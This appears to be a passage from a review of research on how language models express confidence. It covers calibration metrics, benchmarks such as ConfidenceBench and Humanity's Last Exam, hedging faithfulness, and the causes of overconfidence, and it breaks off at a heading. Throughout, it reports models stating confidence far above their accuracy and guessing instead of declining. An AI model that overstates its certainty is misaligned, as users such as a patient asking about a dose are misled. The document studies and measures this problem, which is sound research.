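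Wang and Zhang compared four ways of asking models for their confidence. They tested two sizes of the open model Qwen3, along with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, on 500 trivia questions, 500 that combine facts from several articles, and 500 about a passage. They also repeated each request five times and combined the replies.

| Way of asking | ECE, one reply | AUROC, one reply | ECE, five replies | AUROC, five replies |
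|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with a confidence | 0.235 | 0.72 | 0.121 | 0.81 |
| Two answers, each with a confidence | 0.210 | 0.75 | 0.119 | 0.82 |
| Several answers and "none of the above", adding up to 100% | 0.141 | 0.77 | 0.086 | 0.83 |
| A phrase, turned into a number with a fixed table | 0.254 | 0.70 | 0.146 | 0.79 |

Accuracy stayed between 69% and 71%, so the differences come almost entirely from the stated confidence. Dividing 100% among rival answers probably helps because the model has to consider how it might be wrong. It helped most when overconfidence was most severe. For example, the smaller Qwen3 model got about a quarter of the questions that combine several articles right, and its ECE on them fell from 0.64 to 0.20.

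The same request worsened GPT-5-mini's calibration on the questions about a passage, raising its ECE from 0.01 to 0.10. The model got 94% of those questions right, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.06 of the 0.10, and the rest must have been underconfidence. Lowering confidence, which helps when a model is overconfident, can therefore worsen calibration when the model is nearly always right.

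Combining five replies improved the averages more than any change to the request did. But the combined figure also reflects how often the model repeats an answer, so it doesn't measure stated confidence alone.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) compared words, refusals and numbers as ways for models to express uncertainty on the same logic puzzles. In one puzzle, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one. Asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, a model should express doubt. On 300 such puzzles, the small model Qwen3-4B wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in a sentence, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

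The last result is striking because the researchers counted any rating below 5 as doubt. However, they asked the model how confident it was about the answer, and a model could reasonably report high confidence that the answer is "we can't tell". They also tested only one model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

A model asked for its confidence before it answers can judge only how hard the question looks. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a confidence score that depended on the question's difficulty but not on the answer. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, which would be excellent for a real model. Such a score can help decide which questions to send to a model, but it assigns the same confidence to right and wrong answers to the same question. Most of the studies described here asked for confidence with or after the answer, and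 none varied only the order.

Chatbot users rarely ask for a confidence percentage, so they depend on the hedges a chatbot offers unprompted. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff scored the replies on five criteria, one of which included whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty.

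The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, but sometimes presented outdated information as current. Several also described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A caveat would have made those answers less misleading, but these findings don't measure calibration.

### Small open models

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports some of the largest gaps between stated confidence and accuracy. It audits open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. These models can run on a single graphics card and are much weaker than the leading commercial ones. The main confidence results cover five models trained to follow instructions.

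On MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question, these five models got 16% to 29% of questions right. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Gemma-3-4B had the largest gap, with 16% accuracy and an average stated confidence of about 94%.

The models had to choose a letter without first working through the problem, which partly explains the low accuracy. They stated their confidence in a follow-up reply, as a number between 0 and 1. When the researchers asked for a percentage instead, all five models were still overconfident, and the gap between confidence and accuracy changed by less than 10 points for four of them.

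Karmakar and Chatterjee also compared stated confidence with token probability, the probability a model computes for the letter it chooses. On MMLU-Pro, stated confidence had a higher ECE than token probability for every model. On four easier tests, the difference was usually small, and stated confidence sometimes had the lower ECE. The most serious overconfidence therefore appeared on questions the models usually got wrong.

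Some replies contained no readable confidence number. With one wording of the questions, Mistral-7B gave a readable number in fewer than 5% of its replies on three of the five tests, though it often gave one with other wordings. An average of only the readable replies can leave out most of a model's answers, so Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded any case in which fewer than 80% of the replies had a readable number.

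Small models aren't always overconfident. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) tested one of the same models, the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B, on everyday common-sense questions. It got 82.5% right but stated an average confidence of only 39%. In the earlier study, it got 26% right on MMLU-Pro, with a stated confidence at least 60 points higher. Both studies asked for confidence after the answer, but they used different questions and wordings. A 60-point gap on one test is therefore weak evidence about the same model's gap on another test, and even weaker evidence about a frontier model's.

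### Frontier models

Leading commercial models have done much better on ordinary questions. In ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. A quarter of the questions tested spatial reasoning, a quarter precise arithmetic, and a quarter recall of a particular word in a well-known text. The rest were "unknowable" to anyone who had not seen a particular thing, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The researchers wrote the questions and kept them private, so the models could not have learned the answers in training.

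The table shows results for five of the models and a human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The last column adjusts the Brier score for its uncertainty term, so a model that always states its average accuracy gets 0.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Adjusted Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.28 |
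| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | −0.48 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.50 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but more of Gemini's score comes from answering correctly more often. After the adjustment, Claude's confidence is clearly more informative than Gemini's. The volunteer's confidence is slightly more informative than Claude's, but one person is not a representative sample.

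The researchers also report that five models scored worse than a random guesser who always says 25%, whose Brier score would be 0.1875. This comparison makes some of the models look worse than they should, because the guesser's task is easier to calibrate. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five, but its stated confidence was more useful than always stating its overall accuracy would have been. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, another of the five, did far worse than it would have by always stating its overall accuracy, even though it is newer than several models that did better.

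ConfidenceBench also makes it fairly easy for models to be well calibrated if they can recognize when they are guessing. The prompt gives 25% as the confidence for a random guess, and a quarter of the questions are unknowable and call for a number close to that. The better models reported about 25% on these questions and were somewhat underconfident, because their guesses were right more often than that. The OpenAI models sometimes refused to quote copyrighted books, and ConfidenceBench counted each refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence, which is calibrated by construction.

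*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on harder, more realistic work. The models searched invented financial documents to answer 41 questions, each asked three times, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. They did this both with only the relevant documents and with many irrelevant ones added. Five of the six also took an easier quiz about reading charts. The table shows the results for two of the models. Fable 5's average confidence with all the documents excludes four answers without a numerical confidence rating.

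| | Chart quiz | Relevant documents only | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol: accuracy | 97.1% | 82.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol: average confidence | 97.9% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| Claude Fable 5: accuracy | 97.1% | 89.4% | 77.9% |
| Claude Fable 5: average confidence | 89.3% | 91.8% | 88.2% |

GPT-5.6-sol looked almost perfectly calibrated on the quiz and badly overconfident on the documents, although its average confidence hardly changed. Fable 5's average confidence was also nearly constant, and it was underconfident on the easiest task, overconfident on the hardest and close to calibrated in between. A single test can therefore make a model look well calibrated because its accuracy on those questions happens to match its usual confidence.

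Fable 5 varied its confidence within each task more than GPT-5.6-sol, which stated confidence above 90% for nearly every answer. With all the documents present, Fable 5 got 89% right when it stated at least 90% confidence, 65% when it stated between 80% and 89%, and one out of six when it stated less than 60%. Sánchez's grouped results imply an AUROC of about 0.70 for Fable 5 and 0.57 for GPT-5.6-sol.

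The marking somewhat exaggerated the overconfidence. Sánchez's automatic marker rejected correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". Accepting such variants would change 46 of the roughly 1,470 answers across all six models from wrong to right, raising accuracy by about 3 percentage points. A broader, provisional re-marking had a bigger effect, lowering the share of wrong answers with a stated confidence of 80 or more from 72% to about 50% on the full set of documents. Confident errors remained common, but their exact share depends on the marker.

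*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports similar figures for filling gaps in proofs. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. These are averages, and at one confidence level Gemini 3.1's accuracy differed from its stated confidence by 75 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the better-calibrated models were specially trained to state their confidence. If so, these models' results don't show how well calibrated a model would be without that training.

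### Humanity's Last Exam

Much larger errors for frontier models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that the company Scale AI built with the Center for AI Safety. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes how models give each answer with a confidence, and another model marks the answer against a reference. The calibration error is a relative of ECE that squares the gap in each bin before averaging, then takes the square root:

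Calibration error = √( Σ (nₘ / N) · (accₘ − confₘ)² )

This gives large gaps more weight, so the result is never lower than the ECE for the same bins. In the first results, most models had accuracy below 10% and an error above 80 points. The table below shows some of Scale AI's figures from February 2026, as listed in an encyclopedia article on *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column shows the error each model would have if it always claimed 100% confidence, which is 100 minus its accuracy.

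| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 94 |

The more accurate models have lower calibration errors, but they aren't necessarily better at recognising their mistakes, because a model that gets more questions right has less room to be overconfident. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error is only 4 points lower than it would be if the model always stated 100% confidence. GPT-5 Pro has nearly the same error, but its error would rise far more than Gemini's if it always stated 100% confidence.

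Models with similar accuracy can have very different calibration errors. On Scale AI's leaderboard in August 2025, two models with accuracies of about 20% and 22% had calibration errors of 34 and 72. By autumn 2026, Scale Labs listed a top accuracy of 60.6% on a newer version called Diamond. At that accuracy, even a model that always stated 100% confidence would have an error of only about 39.

Scale AI's choice of questions also inflates the errors. It accepted a question for review only if several leading models failed it, or did no better than chance if it was multiple choice. If a perfectly calibrated model states 80% confidence in 100 answers and gets 80 right, the filter removes those 80 questions. On the remaining 20, the model is 80% confident and always wrong. The effect is strongest for the models used in the filtering, but it extends to later models that make the same mistakes.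 Faulty reference answers add to the problem, because a model could lose points for being confident and right. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's calibration depended heavily on the questions. Its ECE was 0.086 in ConfidenceBench, 0.12 on the proofs and 0.15 in Dai and Wang's mix of exam questions, arithmetic and common misconceptions. On Humanity's Last Exam, its calibration error was equivalent to 0.50. Frontier models can still be greatly overconfident, as the small models were on MMLU-Pro, but only on much harder questions.

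### Do reasoning models do better?

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This could improve calibration, because a model that tries several approaches may express less confidence when they lead to different answers. It could also worsen calibration if a long argument for a wrong answer raises the model's confidence in it.

ConfidenceBench allows a fairly clean comparison because it includes GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. The Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. The corresponding ECEs were 0.078, 0.067 and 0.076, and accuracy varied by no more than two points. The improvement from low to standard is only suggestive, because the Brier scores of repeated runs at low effort typically differed from their mean by 0.016. There is no sign of a further gain at high effort.

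Evidence from other models is mixed. Mazzaccara and colleagues cite research in which step-by-step reasoning reduced overconfidence. But in the study of proofs, Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model and had an ECE of 0.27, more than twice that of GPT-5.2, so skill at reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues also found that small reasoning models still tended to give high numbers, rarely stating a confidence below 50% on mathematics problems.

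Reasoning may also affect whether a model answers at all. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test built around unanswerable questions, in which models trained to reason could be less likely to decline to answer.

### Guessing is a separate problem

A model that doesn't know an answer can decline, guess with a hedge or guess confidently. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models guess in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of a model's failures in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining:

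hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals)

In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. These figures describe how willing the models are to answer and don't show whether their confidence is calibrated.

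Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The first gets the other 40 wrong but states 5% confidence in each of those answers. Its hallucination rate is 100% (40 of 40), even though the low confidence gives the reader reason to doubt every wrong answer. The second declines 38 questions and gives two wrong answers with complete confidence. Its rate is 5% (2 of 40), but the reader has no warning about either mistake. A model can also lower its rate by declining questions it would have answered correctly, because the formula counts declined questions but not correct answers.

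On ConfidenceBench, models expressed doubt either by refusing a question or by giving a low confidence number. Anthropic's models and the newer Gemini models almost never refused, so a test that counted only refusals would not have detected their doubt.

### Why are models overconfident?

One explanation is that the tests developers use to compare and improve models encourage guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that most tests do this because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, guessing is always the better strategy. For example, an answer with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while declining scores nothing.

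They propose taking points off for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs k points and the model has a probability q of being right, its expected score for answering is

q − k(1 − q)

which is above zero only when q is greater than k / (1 + k). With a penalty of 3 points, for example, a model should answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, accept that scoring models only on accuracy partly explains their overconfidence, because it rewards guessing. Scale AI's leaderboard, for example, ranks models by accuracy even though the company calls calibration error an important measure. But this incentive explains guessing better than it explains overstated confidence. Stated confidence doesn't affect the score, so a model could earn the same points by guessing and adding that it is only 10%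 sure.

Another explanation is that people prefer confident answers. Developers train a base model to predict text, then train it to follow instructions, often using people's judgements of which answers are better. If those people favour confident wording, the model may learn to sound sure whether or not it is right.

Proskurina and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-trained versions on three multiple-choice tests. Average stated confidence rose in all nine comparisons, while changes in accuracy ranged from a drop of about 3 points to a gain of about 12. On a school science test, Llama-3.1-8B got 82% right both before and after instruction training, but its stated confidence rose from 49% to 90%.

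This supports the idea that later training makes models more confident, but its effect on calibration was less consistent. The base version of Llama was underconfident by 33 points, while the trained version was overconfident by only 8. Across the nine comparisons, the ECE of stated confidence fell in six and rose in three. By contrast, confidence based on the models' token probabilities became less calibrated in all nine. For Mistral-7B on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, the ECE of this measure rose from 0.012 to 0.223. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on people's preferences, because it covers all the training between the base model and the released version.

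Models may also lack a usable sense of when they are wrong, but Karmakar and Chatterjee's results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. On MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.2-3B's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.085, compared with 0.625 for its stated confidence. The token probabilities therefore gave a fairly accurate estimate of how often the model would be right, but its stated confidence didn't reflect that estimate.

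Mazzaccara and colleagues identified internal features, or patterns of activity, in Qwen3-4B that were linked to expressing certainty or doubt. When they suppressed the 20 features most strongly linked to doubt, the model stopped hedging on puzzles where it had previously hedged correctly. Suppressing the 20 most strongly linked to certainty changed nothing. They conclude that the model is assertive by default and hedges only when a small group of features overrides this.

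Strengthening the doubt features corrected 32 of 34 wrongly certain sentences and 30 of 82 cases in which the model should have said "I don't know", but only one of 241 mistaken ratings of 5. In those cases, the model had already given the number 5 an average probability of 95%, and strengthening the features barely reduced it. At least in this small model, making the wording more cautious can leave the stated number almost unchanged.

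## Should a hedge match the facts or the model's own uncertainty?

Suppose a researcher asks a model when the Suez Canal opened, and the model answers 1867, without hedging. The researcher asks 20 more times and gets 1867 every time. The canal opened in 1869, so a hedge would have helped the reader. But the model's answer never varied, so the unhedged answer accurately reflected its certainty.

Another model answers, without hedging, that the canal opened in 1869. In 20 further attempts, it gives 1869 eleven times and other dates nine times. The answer is right, but its wording doesn't reflect how often the model gives other dates.

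A model is factually calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its answers are correct, and faithfully calibrated if its stated confidence matches its intrinsic confidence. Researchers can score faithfulness on a single answer, even without knowing the correct one, but they need a set of marked answers to measure factual calibration. A model that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is factually calibrated, but it is faithful only if its intrinsic confidence in every answer is also 60%.

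### Scoring a single answer

In their 2024 paper, Yona and colleagues turned faithfulness into a number, using a judge model for most of the work:

1. The model answers a factual question, choosing the most probable word at each step.
2. The judge extracts the claim and rates its decisiveness from 0 to 1.
3. The model answers the question 20 more times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
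4. The judge checks how many of the new answers contradict the original claim.

The model's intrinsic confidence in claim A is the share of new answers that don't contradict it:

conf(A) = 1 − (contradicting answers / 20)

The new answers don't have to repeat the original wording. If the claim is that Barack Obama was born in 1961, for example, "August 4, 1961" doesn't contradict it. The researchers labelled 100 examples by hand, and the confidence scores from their labels had a correlation of 0.97 with the judge's.

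The faithfulness of an answer with n claims is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) · Σ |dec(Aᵢ) − conf(Aᵢ)|

The second Suez model has an intrinsic confidence of 11/20, or 0.55. Its flat answer has a decisiveness of 1, so the answer's faithfulness is 0.55. If the model had written "probably", which the typical reader takes to mean 70%, the faithfulness would have been 0.85. The model that always says 1867 scores 1 for its flat answer. Adding "probably" would lower its score to 0.7, even though the hedge would make the answer less misleading.

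### Averaging over confidence levels

A simple average of these scores rewards models for answering easy questions. If a model never hedges, the faithfulness of each answer equals the model's intrinsic confidence in it, so a model whose confidence averages 0.95 also scores 0.95.

Yona and colleagues therefore use a score called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average the bins with equal weight. A model that never hedges gets about 0.05 in the lowest bin and 0.95 in the highest, and its average across all ten is 0.5. A perfectly faithful model gets 1.

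They treat 0.5 as the baseline for hedging that is unrelated to confidence, but some uninformative habits score higher. Suppose every answer has the same decisiveness d. Writing c for intrinsic confidence, and treating the bins as very narrow:

cMFG = 1 − ∫₀¹ |d − c| dc = 1 − ½ · [d² + (1 − d)²]

The score is 0.5 if the model never hedges (d = 1), 0.71 if it adds "probably" to every answer (d = 0.7), and 0.75 if it calls every answer a coin flip (d = 0.5). Hedging that carries no information about confidence can therefore produce any score from 0.5 to 0.75, so a rise within this range may mean only that the model hedges more.

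### How faithful are models' hedges?

Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of questions, one about people and works, many of them obscure, and the other taken from real users' queries. Without special instructions, none of the models hedged, and their cMFG scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. When told to hedge if uncertain, most barely improved. The best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on the first set, slightly less than it would have scored by adding "probably" to every answer. Adding four worked examples to the instruction lowered Gemini Ultra's score to 0.53.

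The scores leave out questions that a model declined to answer. Refusals rose from about 1% without instructions to 10% when the models were told to hedge, so the scores miss some of the doubt that models expressed by refusing. Among the remaining answers, decisiveness was only weakly related to intrinsic confidence, even in two of the best-scoring cases. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and flatly stated others that they often contradicted.

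*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, including mathematics and science exams. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without hedging instructions, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple instructions for each dataset.

The researchers then had another language model write more elaborate instructions, which described the tested model as highly aware of its own confidence and listed hedges with the probabilities people attach to them. The table shows how these instructions affected answers to the obscure questions, and how a version with the list of hedges but without the claim about self-awareness did. Where instructions by two writers gave slightly different averages, the table shows the higher one.

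| | Simple instruction | List of hedges only | Hedges and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Most of the gain came from the list of hedges. A model that hedges every answer equally could also reach all of these scores, so they don't establish that the hedges followed confidence more closely. Three graduate students compared sets of answers to 120 questions, and 83% of the time they preferred the answers produced with the elaborate instructions to those produced with the simple one, for communicating confidence more helpfully and reliably. Their preference doesn't show that the wording matched the model's confidence.

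Some of the lower scores are hard to interpret. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.00 on one dataset when given no hedging instructions, and another model scored 0.13 on a general knowledge exam. If all ten bins contained answers, even the worst possible hedging would score at least 0.2. Some bins must therefore have been empty, and these scores depend on how the researchers handled empty bins.

In 2026, Yona and colleagues wrote that leading models usually score between 0.5 and 0.7. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, report higher scores, from 0.65 to 0.79, for two models that reason at length before answering. However, they scored the reasoning steps instead of the final answer. They also changed the measure to avoid empty bins, averaging only over the range of confidence that a model uses. If that range is 0.6 to 1, a model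 that never hedges scores 0.8 instead of 0.5, so the higher scores don't show that reasoning models are more faithful. The elaborate instructions from *MetaFaith* barely changed these models' faithfulness scores, although they raised accuracy.

### Letting each model define its own phrases

All of these scores depend on a hedge meaning what people take it to mean. But a model might write "perhaps" whenever its intrinsic confidence is about 90%. This would mislead most readers, though someone who knew the pattern could correct for it.

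In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for such habits in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, using at most one hedge per sentence. For each hedging phrase, they calculated the marker internal confidence, the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences containing it. They kept phrases that appeared at least ten times, and treated the absence of a hedge as its own phrase.

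Within a dataset, a phrase's meaning was fairly consistent. The researchers compared each phrase's average intrinsic confidence in one part of the dataset with the intrinsic confidence of individual sentences in another part. The typical gap was 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. When the average came from a different dataset, the gap grew to 12 to 29 points. For GPT-5, it rose from 11 to 26.

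This is partly because a phrase's meaning shifted with the difficulty of the questions. For eight of the 13 models, the confidence behind a phrase correlated with accuracy across datasets at 0.6 or higher. "Probably" therefore tended to reflect higher intrinsic confidence on easy questions than on hard ones, so a reader would have to interpret it differently for each subject.

Liu and Cohan also conclude that the phrases differed little from one another. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of the phrases' averages was between 8% and 29% of their mean. It is hard to judge whether that spread is small, because the probabilities people assign to the phrases from "about even" to "almost certain" also vary by only about a fifth of their mean.

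The order of the phrases is more informative. For 11 of the 13 models, the order in one dataset had an average rank correlation of at least 0.68 with the order in another. But much of this correlation came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged answers. When unhedged answers were removed, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it didn't fall for one small model. Whether these models hedged was therefore a fairly consistent sign of their confidence, and a much better one than which hedge they used.

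When Liu and Cohan gave four of the models instructions like those in *MetaFaith*, the differences in confidence between phrases shrank in all four, in one case from 29% of the mean to 13%. This fits the suspicion that such instructions raise cMFG partly by making models hedge more often, without helping them choose the right hedge.

### The case for faithfulness

A developer could reduce a model's errors by having it answer only when it is confident. Yona and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that the model would then withhold too many right answers. They say models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising what they don't know.

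In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 had to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its errors from 25% to 5% by abstaining. They estimate that this share would fall below 5% only with an AUROC of at least 0.95, far higher than any they found reported for questions of this kind.

The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Out of 100 questions, the simulated model would answer 36 correctly and 5 wrongly, and decline the other 59. About one in eight of its answers would therefore be wrong. In the simulation, reducing this to one in 20 would mean discarding about 97% of the right answers, although that figure depends heavily on how the highest confidence scores are distributed.

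Hedging lets a model give answers it is unsure of while warning the reader that they may be wrong. Suppose a model has an intrinsic confidence of 60% in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. If it declines to give any of them, the reader loses 60 right answers. If it states them all flatly, the reader gets 40 errors without warning. If it hedges them all, the reader gets the 60 right answers and a reason to check. Yona and colleagues compare this to a doctor, whom patients trust for distinguishing a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis rather than for knowing everything. They propose using the word "hallucination" only for confident errors.

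They also argue that faithfulness is easier to achieve than full factual reliability. To avoid errors, a model needs some internal sign of which answers are true, and for obscure facts there may be none. To be faithful, it only has to express how likely it is to contradict itself, which its parameters already determine. Developers can therefore check faithfulness without an answer key.

The same signal would be useful in a model that can search the web. Without a measure of its own uncertainty, the model may search when it could already answer correctly, or fail to search when it should. It also has no good basis for handling a web page that contradicts its own answer.

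### The case against

A patient who asks a chatbot for the maximum dose of a drug wants to know whether the number is right. How often the model would repeat the number matters only as evidence of whether it is right. If a model's wording exactly matched its intrinsic confidence, its stated confidence would be only as well calibrated to the facts as its intrinsic confidence.

Faithfulness and factual calibration don't reliably go together across datasets either. In *MetaFaith*, the correlation between a model's cMFG and the ECE of its intrinsic confidence ranged from −0.31 to 0.58. A lower ECE is better, so these correlations would be clearly negative if faithful hedging went with good factual calibration, but most were close to zero or positive. Empty bins on easy datasets may have distorted some of them.

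There is some reason to think faithful hedges would still help readers. In the small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, agreement among repeated answers had twice the resolution of stated confidence, so hedges that followed this agreement would have helped readers more in deciding which answers to trust.

But faithful hedges would give no warning about an error that the model repeats every time, like the 1867 date. Yona and colleagues accept this, calling such errors "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can fix, and they present faithfulness as a complement to adding that knowledge. This fairly answers the charge that they are giving up on accuracy. Still, the benefit of faithfulness depends on how many of a model's errors come with low intrinsic confidence.

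Other researchers hope to catch consistent errors by finding a representation of truth inside the model that its answers don't reveal. Yona and colleagues support the search but doubt it will succeed for the whole range of obscure facts. They point out that detectors trained to recognise true statements from a model's internal activity often generalise poorly.

#### Does resampling measure belief?

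Consistency is only a proxy for what a model "believes", and it can mislead, for example when a claim is vague and therefore hard to contradict. If a model says that the canal opened in the nineteenth century, that claim will get an intrinsic confidence of nearly 100% even if each new answer gives a different year in that century.

The score can change greatly with the method used to estimate intrinsic confidence. Without hedging instructions, Qwen2.5-7B had a cMFG of 0.52 on the obscure questions when Liu and colleagues estimated confidence by resampling, 0.27 when they used the percentage that the model stated on request, and 0.13 when they used the probability of the exact answer. The probability of the exact answer is a poor guide to belief because it multiplies the probabilities of all the words, so a long answer gets a low value even if the model is sure of its content.

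Better estimates of a model's confidence also differ. Gani and colleagues applied three estimates to the same passages of reasoning. One used the probabilities of the model's next words, another combined such probabilities with the model's internal states, and the third resampled each step ten times from the same starting point. Across whole passages, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the estimate from word probabilities but only 0.10 with the one from resampling. The same wording can therefore look moderately faithful to the model's confidence or almost unrelated to it, depending on the estimate.

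Yona and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in 2024, noting that their framework works with any estimate of confidence. Their definition of faithfulness therefore doesn't depend on a particular estimate, but it also doesn't help researchers decide which one to trust. Their 2026 paper adds that models already have usable confidence signals, which other researchers have used as rewards in training. Gani and colleagues suggest that a model may not have a single confidence signal to express. If they are right, faithfulness is less clearly defined as a goal than the argument that it is feasible assumes.

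#### Can a model learn the style without the substance?

The 2026 paper warns that a model could learn to sound faithful by following a simple rule, such as hedging whenever a question mentions someone obscure. Gani and colleagues found a clear case where a model's wording changed without a matching change in its confidence. They compared an ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B with one that other researchers had trained on long examples of reasoning. On graduate-level questions, average decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, as the trained version wrote more hesitations and self-corrections, but its intrinsic confidence rose slightly on both of their estimates.

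Users may also prefer confident answers, and constant hedging can make a model look incompetent. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can flag a single date or line of code as uncertain without hedging the rest of the answer. They don't propose hedging in creative writing.

#### When the two aims conflict

Suppose a developer finds that a model is right only 80% of the time when it gives the same answer 20 times out of 20. The developer could have the model add "very likely" to such answers. Its hedges would then match its accuracy more closely but its intrinsic confidence less closely. This would be an improvement for the patient asking about a dose.

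In practice, it is still possible to match hedges more closely to both the facts and the model's own uncertainty. Yeh and colleagues developed a method that adjusts an estimate of the model's confidence, then rewords the answer to reflect the adjusted confidence. They report substantial improvements in both faithfulness and factual calibration. Both can improve because models start far from either goal. If a model states an answer flatly but contradicts it half the time, and such answers are right about half the time, adding a hedge brings the wording closer to both.

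## How are the claims in a long answer marked true or false?

Researchers can check a model's answer to a short question against a key, but no key exists for a long answer such as a biography, because the model decides what to include. The biography may contain 30 claims, some true and some false, so researchers split it into claims and check each one.

Suppose a model writes this about the man behind the Suez Canal:

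> Ferdinand de Lesseps was a French diplomat, born in Versailles in 1805. He led the building of the Suez Canal, which I think opened in 1867. It was a magnificent achievement. He probably learned to ride as a boy.

A typical automatic checker works through the paragraph in five steps:

1. Split it into claims. The first sentence contains three: his profession, his birthplace and his year of birth.
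2. Make each claim stand alone, for example by replacing "he" with "Ferdinand de Lesseps".
3. Set aside whatever nobody could check, such as the opinion that the canal was magnificent.
4. Search for evidence in Wikipedia or on the web.
5. Ask a judge model whether the evidence supports each claim.

A study of calibration also has to record each claim's hedge, while keeping it out of the claim that the judge checks. If the search finds nothing about riding, the result looks like this:

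| Claim to check | Hedge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ferdinand de Lesseps was a French diplomat | none | Supported |
| Ferdinand de Lesseps was born in Versailles | none | Supported |
| Ferdinand de Lesseps was born in 1805 | none | Supported |
| Ferdinand de Lesseps led the building of the Suez Canal | none | Supported |
| The Suez Canal opened in 1867 | "I think" | Contradicted |
| Ferdinand de Lesseps learned to ride as a boy | "probably" | No evidence found |

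Once each hedge has a number, every claim has a stated confidence and a true-or-false outcome, like a short answer, but every step in this process can introduce errors.

### FActScore, SAFE and their successors

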